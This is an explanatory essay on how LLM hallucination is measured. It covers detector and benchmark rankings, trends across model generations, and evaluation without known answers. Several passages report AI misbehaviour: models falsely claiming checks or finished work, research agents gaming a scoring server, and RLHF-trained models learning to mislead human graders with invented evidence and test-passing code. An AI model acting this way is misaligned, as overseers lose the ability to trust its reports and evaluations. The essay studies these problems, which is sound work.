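There is stronger evidence that a detector's success depends on the kind of error, because Tan and colleagues found the same for errors that models repeat in every sample. Probes of hidden states did best in their study. Kim and colleagues also found that methods based on internal states detected confabulations better than semantic illusions, while methods based on the model's stated doubt did worst on confabulations.

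### Do detectors keep their rank on other tasks?

If two tasks both measure hallucination, a detector that does well on one should usually do well on the other. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 ways of estimating uncertainty. Its four tasks required models to stay within a supplied text, answer short questions, write long factual answers and reject questions about things that don't exist. It used Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models because people had already annotated their responses for the first task.

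To compare the rankings they used Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of estimators and asks whether two rankings put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the model stayed the same and the task changed, $\tau$ averaged between 0.09 and 0.13, so an estimator that beats another on one task has only about a 55% chance of beating it on a different task. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, $\tau$ was between 0.30 and 0.71, depending on the task, so the better estimator on one model has a 65% to 86% chance of also being better on another.

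The estimators don't agree much on individual answers either. Among the seven best, three that rely on the probability of the response ranked answers similarly, with correlations of at least 0.78. One that looks for contradictions between sampled responses correlated only weakly with the others. All of them are supposed to measure uncertainty, so they either measure different aspects of it or measure it poorly.

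When Llama-2-13B worked from a supplied text, response length predicted hallucinations better than any of the 46 estimators, with an AUROC of 0.75. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. The grading partly explains this, because a response failed if any part of it was unsupported, and a longer response has more parts. Among responses of similar length, the number of tokens barely predicted hallucinations. The probability of the response still helped predict them for Mistral at every length, but it was no better than chance for either Llama model.

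Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets in OpenHalDet, using four main models. Every detector scored the same saved answers, so differences in prompts or sampling can't explain the results. These are some of the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | Questions | Summaries | School mathematics | Theorems | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, comparing similarity | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
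| SelfCheckGPT, looking for contradictions | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy, from five samples | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on graded answers | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The two versions of SelfCheckGPT differ only in how they compare the samples, but one is clearly better on school mathematics and the other on theorems. The probe does well partly because it was trained on graded answers from the same datasets, which a company with a new task would not have. Access to a model's internals, which white-box detectors have, doesn't guarantee better detection. For Llama 3.2 3B, white-box detectors ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 and averaged 0.66, the same average as detectors that used only text.

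OpenHalDet uses GPT-4o-mini to label answers and excludes abstentions, so detectors get no credit for flagging "I don't know". But it counts faulty programs and wrong tool calls as hallucinations, which makes the term much broader than false statements. Many of the benchmark's task averages are also just above 0.5 and apparently none are below it, although a detector that works no better than chance should score below 0.5 about half the time. The scoring may therefore have reversed the output of detectors that ranked answers the wrong way round, which would inflate the weakest detectors' scores.

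Some of the disagreement in both studies is reasonable, because adding a detail to a summary and inventing a biography for a person who doesn't exist are different failures, and one signal need not reveal both. A good result on short questions therefore doesn't justify calling a method a general hallucination detector.

### Do benchmarks rank models the same way?

To show that two benchmarks rank models differently, we need at least two models that have been tested on both, in the same versions and with the same settings. This can be hard, as it is for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June 2026, the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 28% on AA-Omniscience, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The denominator for each rate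 is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly.

The results The Decoder reported for HalluHard, the test built on three-turn conversations, can't show whether that benchmark agrees with the blogger's ranking. They cover earlier models, including GLM-4.7, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, none of which appears in the blogger's list. An earlier model's results are also a poor substitute for a later one's. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Fable 5 had a rate of 48% in June, and Fable 5.1 had a rate of about 73% in September.

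The ranking of GLM-5.2's 28% rate is also out of date, because the figure predates version 1.1. On that version, Artificial Analysis lists Command A+ with the third-lowest rate, 14%, behind the two Gemini 4 models.

Even with matching versions, a model could have a low rate on AA-Omniscience and a high one on HalluHard without either test being wrong. AA-Omniscience tests short facts, while HalluHard also checks the sources that a model cites. A model might admit that it doesn't know an obscure date but still misstate a court decision it cites when writing a page about a legal doctrine.

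Settings can affect the measured hallucination rate more than the choice of model does. On HalluHard, Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search hallucinated in 38.2%, about eight percentage points more than Opus 4.5 with search. AA-Omniscience doesn't allow search.

arrowtsx tried to confirm the AA-Omniscience ranking with a programming question that contained an impossible requirement. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote code for it anyway, while GLM-5.2 pointed out the problem. This agrees with the two models' scores on AA-Omniscience. But it is one response from each model at a temperature of 1, and either might have answered differently on a second try.

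### Valid for one use

Researchers who develop these measures can reply that a measure only has to work for its purpose. Suppose a company has 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and its staff have time to check 200. If they choose at random, they will find about 40 errors. If they check the 200 answers that a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 ranks as most suspect, they will find about 90 (assuming the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width). The detector is useful to them even if it responds to length rather than truth, as long as longer answers continue to be wrong more often.

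This is a good defence, and Agnimo and colleagues take a similar view. They reject a universal hallucination detector and recommend starting with different estimators depending on the task and the developer's level of access to the model. They also say that developers should test an estimator under the conditions in which they plan to use it.

The defence covers only the use that someone has tested. In the example, about 110 of the 800 unchecked answers (14%) are still wrong, so the staff can't treat those answers as safe. If most of these are errors the model repeats with confidence, they may also be the hardest for a reader to notice. If the company tells its model to write shorter answers, a detector that relied on length may stop working, even though its published AUROC is unchanged.

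Whether a detector should flag answers that express uncertainty also depends on its purpose. Staff who review answers before customers see them have reason to check an unsure answer, so the flag is useful to them. For a company measuring how often its model misleads people, the same flag is a false alarm, because the answer has already warned the reader.

The AA-Omniscience benchmark can reasonably help a buyer compare how models behave when they don't know a short fact, but it provides little evidence of whether a model will misquote a contract. For legal work, Artificial Analysis runs a separate test, Harvey LAB-AA, which checks model-written documents against their sources and gives no credit to any that contain a material hallucination.

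## Do hallucination rates fall as models become more capable?

On some tests, hallucination rates have fallen as models have become more capable, but on others they have risen and fallen irregularly. Two tests can rank the same models differently, so a trend has to be measured on a single test, with the same questions, grader and denominator throughout.

### Long answers with citations

The clearest fall appears in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), the test that uses three-turn conversations. For legal, research and medical questions, its hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that were hallucinated. For programming, where answers rarely cite sources, the rate is the share of answers that contain an invented package, function or installation command. Each rate below is the average across the four subjects.

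| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 64.8% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | |

In all three families, the larger or newer models hallucinated less. But most of these comparisons are between models of different sizes from the same generation. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are from successive generations, so the table provides little evidence about progress over time.

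The "Thinking" models work through a problem in text before they answer, which lowered GPT-5's hallucination rate by seven percentage points. But DeepSeek's reasoning model had a slightly higher rate than its ordinary one, at 76.8% compared with 75.8%.

Web search greatly lowered the average rates, but its effect varied by subject. Opus 4.5's rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical questions but rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate fell on three subjects and rose from 33.5% to 35.6% on legal questions. Chance could explain both small rises. Some of the remaining errors come from the search tools. The models couldn't open PDFs directly from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Better search tools might therefore lower the rate without any change in the model.

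### Short facts from memory

Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly) did not consistently fall.

On AA-Omniscience, the Claude 4.5 models rank in the opposite order from HalluHard. Mr Branding (2025), a blog whose figures for Haiku and Grok 4 match those of Jackson and colleagues, lists hallucination rates of 26% for Haiku, 48% for Sonnet and 58% for Opus. Different instructions probably explain much of the reversal. AA-Omniscience's instructions encourage models to admit when they don't know, and Haiku, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly, often did so. HalluHard prompts models for a long answer with citations, and Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far less often in long answers than in short ones.

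General capability is also a poor guide to hallucination rates. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored within one point of each other on the company's index of overall ability, but their hallucination rates on the first version of AA-Omniscience were 15%, 51% and 54%, respectively.

On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon was 10 points more accurate than Argon and scored nine points higher on the overall index, but its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 4% for Argon. Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5.

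The rate has also gone up and down from one leading model to the next. The table gives rates on the first version of the test, in order of release, and leaves out some models in between.

| OpenAI model | Rate | Anthropic model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% |

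The figures for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 come from Mr Branding, those for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from arrowtsx, and the other three from Jackson and colleagues and Artificial Analysis. Reasoning settings may differ between entries, so small differences mean little, but a swing from 51% to 86% and back is hard to dismiss.

### What developers report

OpenAI reported a similar reversal in April 2025, in its system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the older o1 had a hallucination rate of 16%, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Yet o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% to 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones. It attributed o4-mini's result partly to the model's size, since smaller models know less, and said that the causes needed more research.

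The PersonQA figures fit that explanation. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%.

The University of Hong Kong ran its own test, in which a higher score means fewer factual hallucinations. OpenAI's o3 scored 49 and o4-mini 44, below GPT-4o at 53 and GPT-4.1 at 59, but the later GPT-5 Thinking scored 72.

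OpenAI's later system cards use different test prompts. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. AIGazine reports that the share of false claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so the rate rose before it fell.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Testing on earlier models' known mistakes may exaggerate the improvement, as it probably did for GPT-4 in 2023.

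Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, includes questions in 12 languages drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the card, reports that Mythos Preview had the lowest share of wrong answers on these questions, 12.1%. The guide adds that the model tended to answer that it was unsure, so its low error rate came partly from abstaining.

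### Knowledge, abstention and length

A model can give fewer false answers because it knows more or because it abstains more often. For AA-Omniscience, simple arithmetic can separate the two. If $c$ is accuracy and $H$ is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is

$$i = (1-c)H$$

GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had an $H$ of 81%, so it was wrong on 49% of all questions. On the same version of the test, Astra got 63% right and had an $H$ of 51%, so it was wrong on 19%. The change between two models splits exactly into two parts:

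$$\Delta i = -\bar H\,\Delta c + (1-\bar c)\,\Delta H$$

where $\bar c$ and $\bar H$ are the averages of the old and new values. Greater accuracy contributes $-0.66 \times 0.24$, a fall of about 16 percentage points. The lower $H$ contributes $0.49 \times (-0.30)$, a fall of about 15 points. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from knowing more answers, and half from guessing less often without them. (The split is only approximate as an explanation, because $H$ also depends a little on what a model knows.)

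The share of wrong answers rises from about 2% for Argon to 4.6% for Carbon. Carbon's greater accuracy lowers the share by 0.8 points, but its higher $H$ raises it by 3.3 points. The higher $H$ means that Carbon is more likely than Argon to attempt questions it can't answer correctly.

Longer answers can also increase the number of false claims, even when the rate per claim falls. Fan and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 on legal questions at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, its hallucination rate fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%, but the number of claims they extracted rose from 1,184 to 1,454. The number of false claims therefore rose by 19%, from about 547 to 651. The real increase may have been larger, because they took at most five claims from each answer. GPT-5.2 also made more claims when it reasoned, but its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with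 no reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, so it made about a third fewer false claims.

The GPT-5.2 system card may show the same effect. From GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share of false claims fell by 47%, but the share of responses with at least one major error fell by only 34%, from 8.8% to 5.8%. Longer responses would produce this gap, although the two figures also differ in which errors they count.

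### When the questions change

Developers and testers regularly replace tests that have become too easy, which can create a false trend or hide a real one. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on the first version of AA-Omniscience and 4% on version 1.1, a few weeks later. Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%. Google's newer model, Carbon, hallucinated more than Argon on the same version of the test, but comparing Argon's September figure of 15% with Carbon's October figure of 11% would suggest the opposite.

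Artificial Analysis attributes most models' lower scores on version 1.1 to the removal of questions that had become too easy. The fall in Argon's hallucination rate must have come from other changes, such as the corrected questions, the new questions or the new grader, because removing questions that a model answers correctly lowers its accuracy but leaves $H$ unchanged.

A new grader can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grading models for its overall index and reported that scores rose slightly because the grading was more robust. OpenAI warns against directly comparing scores in the Astra card with those in earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change. Vectara, which tests whether models stay consistent with a source text, has moved its leaderboard to a larger, harder dataset.

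A test can also hide progress if the testers select questions for their difficulty. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models against simulated worlds whose true state the testers know. It reports separate results for the 12 hardest combinations of level and text format. At least five models had a hallucination rate of 20% or more on each of these. o3 averaged 15.5% across the 12, and the much newer GPT-5.5, with reasoning on, averaged 17.1%. Each model had the lower rate on five combinations, and they tied on two. GPT-5.5 shows no overall improvement on this selection, but it may have improved on the easier combinations left out.

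Results on an old test can be equally misleading. Fan and colleagues note that even without web search, models in the GPT-5 family can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, the family's lowest rate without search is 53.8%.

Users may also bring harder tasks to better models. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, and one question in ten is hard. Its overall error rate is 3.8%. A new model halves both rates, to 1% and 10%, but people now trust it with more difficult work, so four questions in ten are hard. Its overall error rate is 4.6%, higher than before even though the new model is more accurate on both kinds of question. Some of the new tasks may have answers that no person can grade.

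### Errors that add up

Even a low error rate might be too high for long tasks. An argument associated with Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, treats an answer as a chain of steps. If each step goes wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, and the model never corrects an error, the probability that all $n$ steps are right is

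$$P(\text{no errors}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, this is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, it is less than one in 20,000. If the steps are tokens, a page of text has hundreds of them.

The formula is correct, but even under these assumptions a better model can do much longer tasks. The chance of finishing without an error is 50% for a task of about $0.69/e$ steps, which is 69 steps when $e$ is 1% and about 690 when it is 0.1%. The argument would show that long tasks are impossible only if error rates stopped falling.

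Real errors aren't independent, however. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of the steps in one task out of ten, perhaps because it doesn't know the subject, and never wrong in the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but 90% of its 100-step tasks are free of errors, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. Errors can also carry over, as in HalluHard, where models sometimes repeated false references from earlier turns. This adds errors to conversations that already have one, but it doesn't reduce the share of conversations with no errors, which depends only on how likely the first mistake is.

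The assumption that errors are never corrected matters more. Suppose a model checks each step, repairs a share $d$ of its errors, and spoils a share $b$ of its correct steps by "correcting" them. The error rate per step becomes

$$e' = e(1-d) + (1-e)b$$

If the check repairs 90% of errors and never makes a correct step wrong, $e'$ is 0.1% and about 90% of 100-step tasks are free of errors. If it also makes one in 200 correct steps wrong, that share drops to 55%, so a check that introduces errors can undo much of its own benefit.

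Some evidence suggests that models recover from mistakes. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 64% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 complex jobs on a computer's command line. On Artificial Analysis' overall index, it produced an average of 123,000 tokens per task. If the Terminal-Bench tasks took about as many, and any wrong token ruined a task, Carbon could complete 64% of them only if it made about one error per 275,000 tokens. That seems implausible for a model that is wrong on 7% of the short factual questions it attempts. More likely, many of its errors don't affect the result and it corrects others, for instance when a program fails to run.

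OpenAI says it trains its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The results on legal questions suggest this can also help with facts, since GPT-5.2 hallucinated much less with reasoning than without it. But more reasoning effort did not consistently help. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, and Opus 4.5 barely improved with more effort.

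Checking works best when something outside the model reveals the error, such as a program failing. A model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it in every sample will probably confirm it when it checks. Models can also report checks they never made. The Astra card includes coding tasks chosen to provoke false claims about checks and finished work. At maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading reports four times as often as Astra did.

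### Predicting the next model

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models on AA-Omniscience fell from 81% for GPT-5 to 51% for GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.5 later scored 86%. A developer can raise or lower this rate by changing how readily a model answers, and outsiders can't predict those choices from earlier scores.

Accuracy seems easier to predict because larger models generally learn more, but there are exceptions here too. On the first version of the test, Argon was five points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although it scored 23 points higher on the overall index.

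On HalluHard, the hallucination rate for OpenAI's reasoning models fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. The next generation's rate would be about 43% if it fell by another 11 points, or about 45% if it fell by the same proportion (17%). Two data points can't show which pattern is right, but the projections are close for one generation. Five generations ahead, the first pattern gives a rate below zero and the second gives 21%.

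If hallucination rates have fallen consistently on an unchanged test, it is reasonable to forecast, cautiously, that the next model will have a lower rate on that test, provided that the developer trains it in much the same way and the testers use the same settings. The fall doesn't support a forecast for other kinds of question. GPT-5.2 Thinking made false claims at a rate of 0.8% on prompts modelled on everyday ChatGPT use and 53.8% on HalluHard. Even which of two models hallucinates less may depend on the test, since Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated less than Haiku 4.5 on HalluHard but more than twice as often on AA-Omniscience.

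## Can hallucination be measured when no person knows the right answer?

Testers need correct labels to count errors, to correct for a fallible grader and to set a conformal threshold. Karbasi and colleagues' theorem on automatic detection also assumes that someone can label errors correctly. If a model is more accurate than its graders, they will mark some correct answers as errors and miss some real errors.

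Suppose experts write an answer key for 1,000 yes-or-no questions about drug interactions and get 100 of them wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, and the tester wrongly records 100 hallucinations. A model that gives the same answers as the experts scores 100%, although a tenth of its answers are false. The correction for grader error doesn't help, because it requires the experts' error rate, and only someone who knew which of their answers were wrong could calculate it.

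### Looking for contradictions

A tester who can't check an answer can still check whether two answers are consistent. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives only 40%, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied such rules to chess, forecasting and legal decisions in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They included chess because programs such as Leela Chess Zero already play far better than people. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

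| Model and task | What should hold | How often it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, boards without pawns | Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the rating | Ratings differed by more than 0.25 on 0.6% of 200,000 positions |
| Leela, positions with one legal move | Playing the move doesn't change the rating | Ratings differed by more than 0.25 on 0.05% of 400,000 positions |
| GPT-4, an event and its opposite | The two probabilities add up to 100% | The total was off by more than 20 points for 10.9% of 175 pairs |
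| GPT-4, Bayes' rule | $P(A \mid B)P(B) = P(B \mid A)P(A)$ | The two sides differed by more than 4 points for 58.8% of 51 sets |
| GPT-3.5, bail decisions | A worse criminal record doesn't turn a refusal into bail | It did for 78 of 1,560 suspects (5%) |

Leela's failures were rare but sometimes severe. In one position from a master-level game, it estimated its chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, then lowered the estimate to 0% after the move was played. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

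A contradiction proves that the model has made an error, but consistency doesn't prove that its answers are true. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and their exact opposites, and contradicts itself on eight pairs. Exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least eight of the 200 answers are false. In each of the other 92 pairs, the two answers are either both right or both wrong. If $v$ is the share of pairs that contradict each other, the error rate $r$ satisfies

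$$\frac{v}{2} \;\leq\; r \;\leq\; 1 - \frac{v}{2}$$

which here means anything from 4% to 96%. A model that never contradicts itself could have any error rate at all.

In practice, consistent models may still tend to be accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions whose outcomes were known to the testers but came after the models' training data ended. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). One check compares $P(A)P(B \mid A)$ with the probability the model gives to both events happening. Across forecasters, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Violations of the rule about opposites had correlations of 0.60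 and −0.36, so how well consistency predicts accuracy depends heavily on the check.

Paleka and colleagues then adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent. The forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster could pass several of the checks, including the one about opposites, by answering 50% to everything. Consistency may therefore help compare models that nobody has trained to be consistent, but it would become less informative once developers optimised for it.

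### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof can show that a claim is true even if no person knew the answer beforehand. In October 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 of the resulting mathematical manuscripts, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in computer science. Mathematicians have not confirmed such claims, and expert review of a major result often takes months or years, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

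OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. An author writes the claim and every step of its proof in Lean, which accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. An author can fill a gap with the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept an unproved step for the time being, so readers need to check that no "sorry" remains. When OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten other results in August, Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry".

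The checker certifies only the formal statement, which may differ from the claim in the manuscript. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an author accidentally defines "prime" to include every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because any even number $n$ is the sum of 1 and $n-1$, which are both odd. Lean would accept it, although it doesn't settle Goldbach's conjecture. A person has to read the definitions and the final statement to catch this, but that is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. OpenAI takes responsibility in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* for the correctness of the August manuscripts and Lean proofs, which it helped to prepare.

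By 7 October, about 42% of the main results in the larger collection had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If every Lean statement matches its manuscript, at most 58% of the main results can be false. The actual share of false results is probably far lower, because a result without a Lean proof may still be correct. OpenAI warns that some of these results could contain errors. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others.

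Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but this isn't a hallucination rate. It counts only problems that people found within about a day, and some of the revisions merely clarified conditions. OpenAI had also chosen which results to publish, whereas a rate for the model would have to include every false proof it presented as correct for any of the 4,000 problems. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that one group of manuscripts may include several proofs of the same result, so the divisor is also uncertain.

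### Labels from a weaker supervisor

Most claims can't be written in Lean. For those, people might train a strong model on their own imperfect labels and hope that it learns what they meant without copying their mistakes. The strong model could then act as a grader. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human supervisor:

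1. They trained a small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy.
2. They used the small model to label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

The score is the share of the gap between the small model and the best version of the large one that the second step recovers:

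$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model gets 60% right, the large model trained on correct labels gets 90%, and the one trained on the small model's labels gets 84%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.8.

On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was only about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when the researchers rewarded the student for making confident predictions even when they contradicted the labels. The method usually recovered only about 10% of the gap in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like grading.

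Even a PGR of 0.8 might not be enough for measuring hallucination. Suppose the student in the example above grades another model's answers and is right 84% of the time, whether an answer is true or false. If that model's true error rate is 1%, the student will mark about 17% of its answers as false.

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their test may be too easy. Future models will probably be good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more readily than the large models in the test copied the small model's errors. The large models had also read much human writing on tasks like those in the test, whereas knowledge that no person has may be harder to draw out.

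Later results are mixed. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the supervisor and the student were closer in size, which is discouraging if people have to supervise systems far more capable than they are. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training briefly on the weak labels doesn't produce the right answers even with unlimited data.

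The highest scores come from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat tasks, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model.

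The agents could also get the PGR of each idea they tried from a server. The server needed correct labels to calculate it, and nobody would have those for questions beyond human knowledge. Even with these scores, some agents exploited the setup. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries, but a team without an answer key might mistake them for successes.

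### Finding out what the model takes to be true

A model might hold the right information internally even when its answers are wrong. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu called extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains, they distinguished a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents as true, from a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the available evidence.

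Suppose a model has worked out from raw laboratory data that a drug damages the liver after five years, while its graders have only a favourable one-year report. If asked whether the drug is safe, a direct translator would say no and a human simulator would say yes. The two give the same answers to every question that the graders judge correctly, so the developer can't use those questions to tell which one it has trained. On the drug question, the graders would mark the direct translator's correct answer as a hallucination and accept the human simulator's false one.

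Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training that rewards answers people approve of, can make this problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with rewards that imitated human judgement. People judged the models' answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question about a long text and ten for each program. The table gives the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct.

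| Task | What the reward imitated | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | People's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Testers who run two simple checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The graders' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A company that relied on these graders would have reported a clear fall in errors that hadn't happened. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that passed the graders' own tests but failed others. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

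The judges had little time and the models were small, so the figures may not apply to expert reviewers or current systems. The experiment also doesn't show that the models knew the right answers. But Wen and colleagues did not train the models to deceive, so wrong answers can become more persuasive as a side effect of ordinary training.

Researchers have tried to bypass the answer and read the model's internal states. In 2022 Collin Burns and others introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe without any correct labels. The researchers give the model each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe turns the hidden states into two probabilities, $p_+$ and $p_-$, and training makes this quantity small:

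$$(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first term rewards a probe that treats the two versions as opposites, and the second rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the formula doesn't show which version is true. It also doesn't distinguish truth from any other property that divides the pairs equally well, such as whether someone mentioned in the prompt agrees with the claim.

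Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this weakness in several methods that use no labels or only labels for easier questions. In one experiment, they added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, and the methods became less accurate. In another, they used prompts asking whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. No method handled these tests reliably, and combining several helped only partly. For the fully unsupervised probes, the researchers also followed earlier work in using correct labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true", which someone without labels would have to guess.

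These methods can still outperform human graders when the model has already learned a clear concept of the property being labeled. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. The method worked well at predicting a writer's gender, a task on which human labels were only 60% accurate. The researchers could confirm this because the dataset included each writer's gender. In another test, they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

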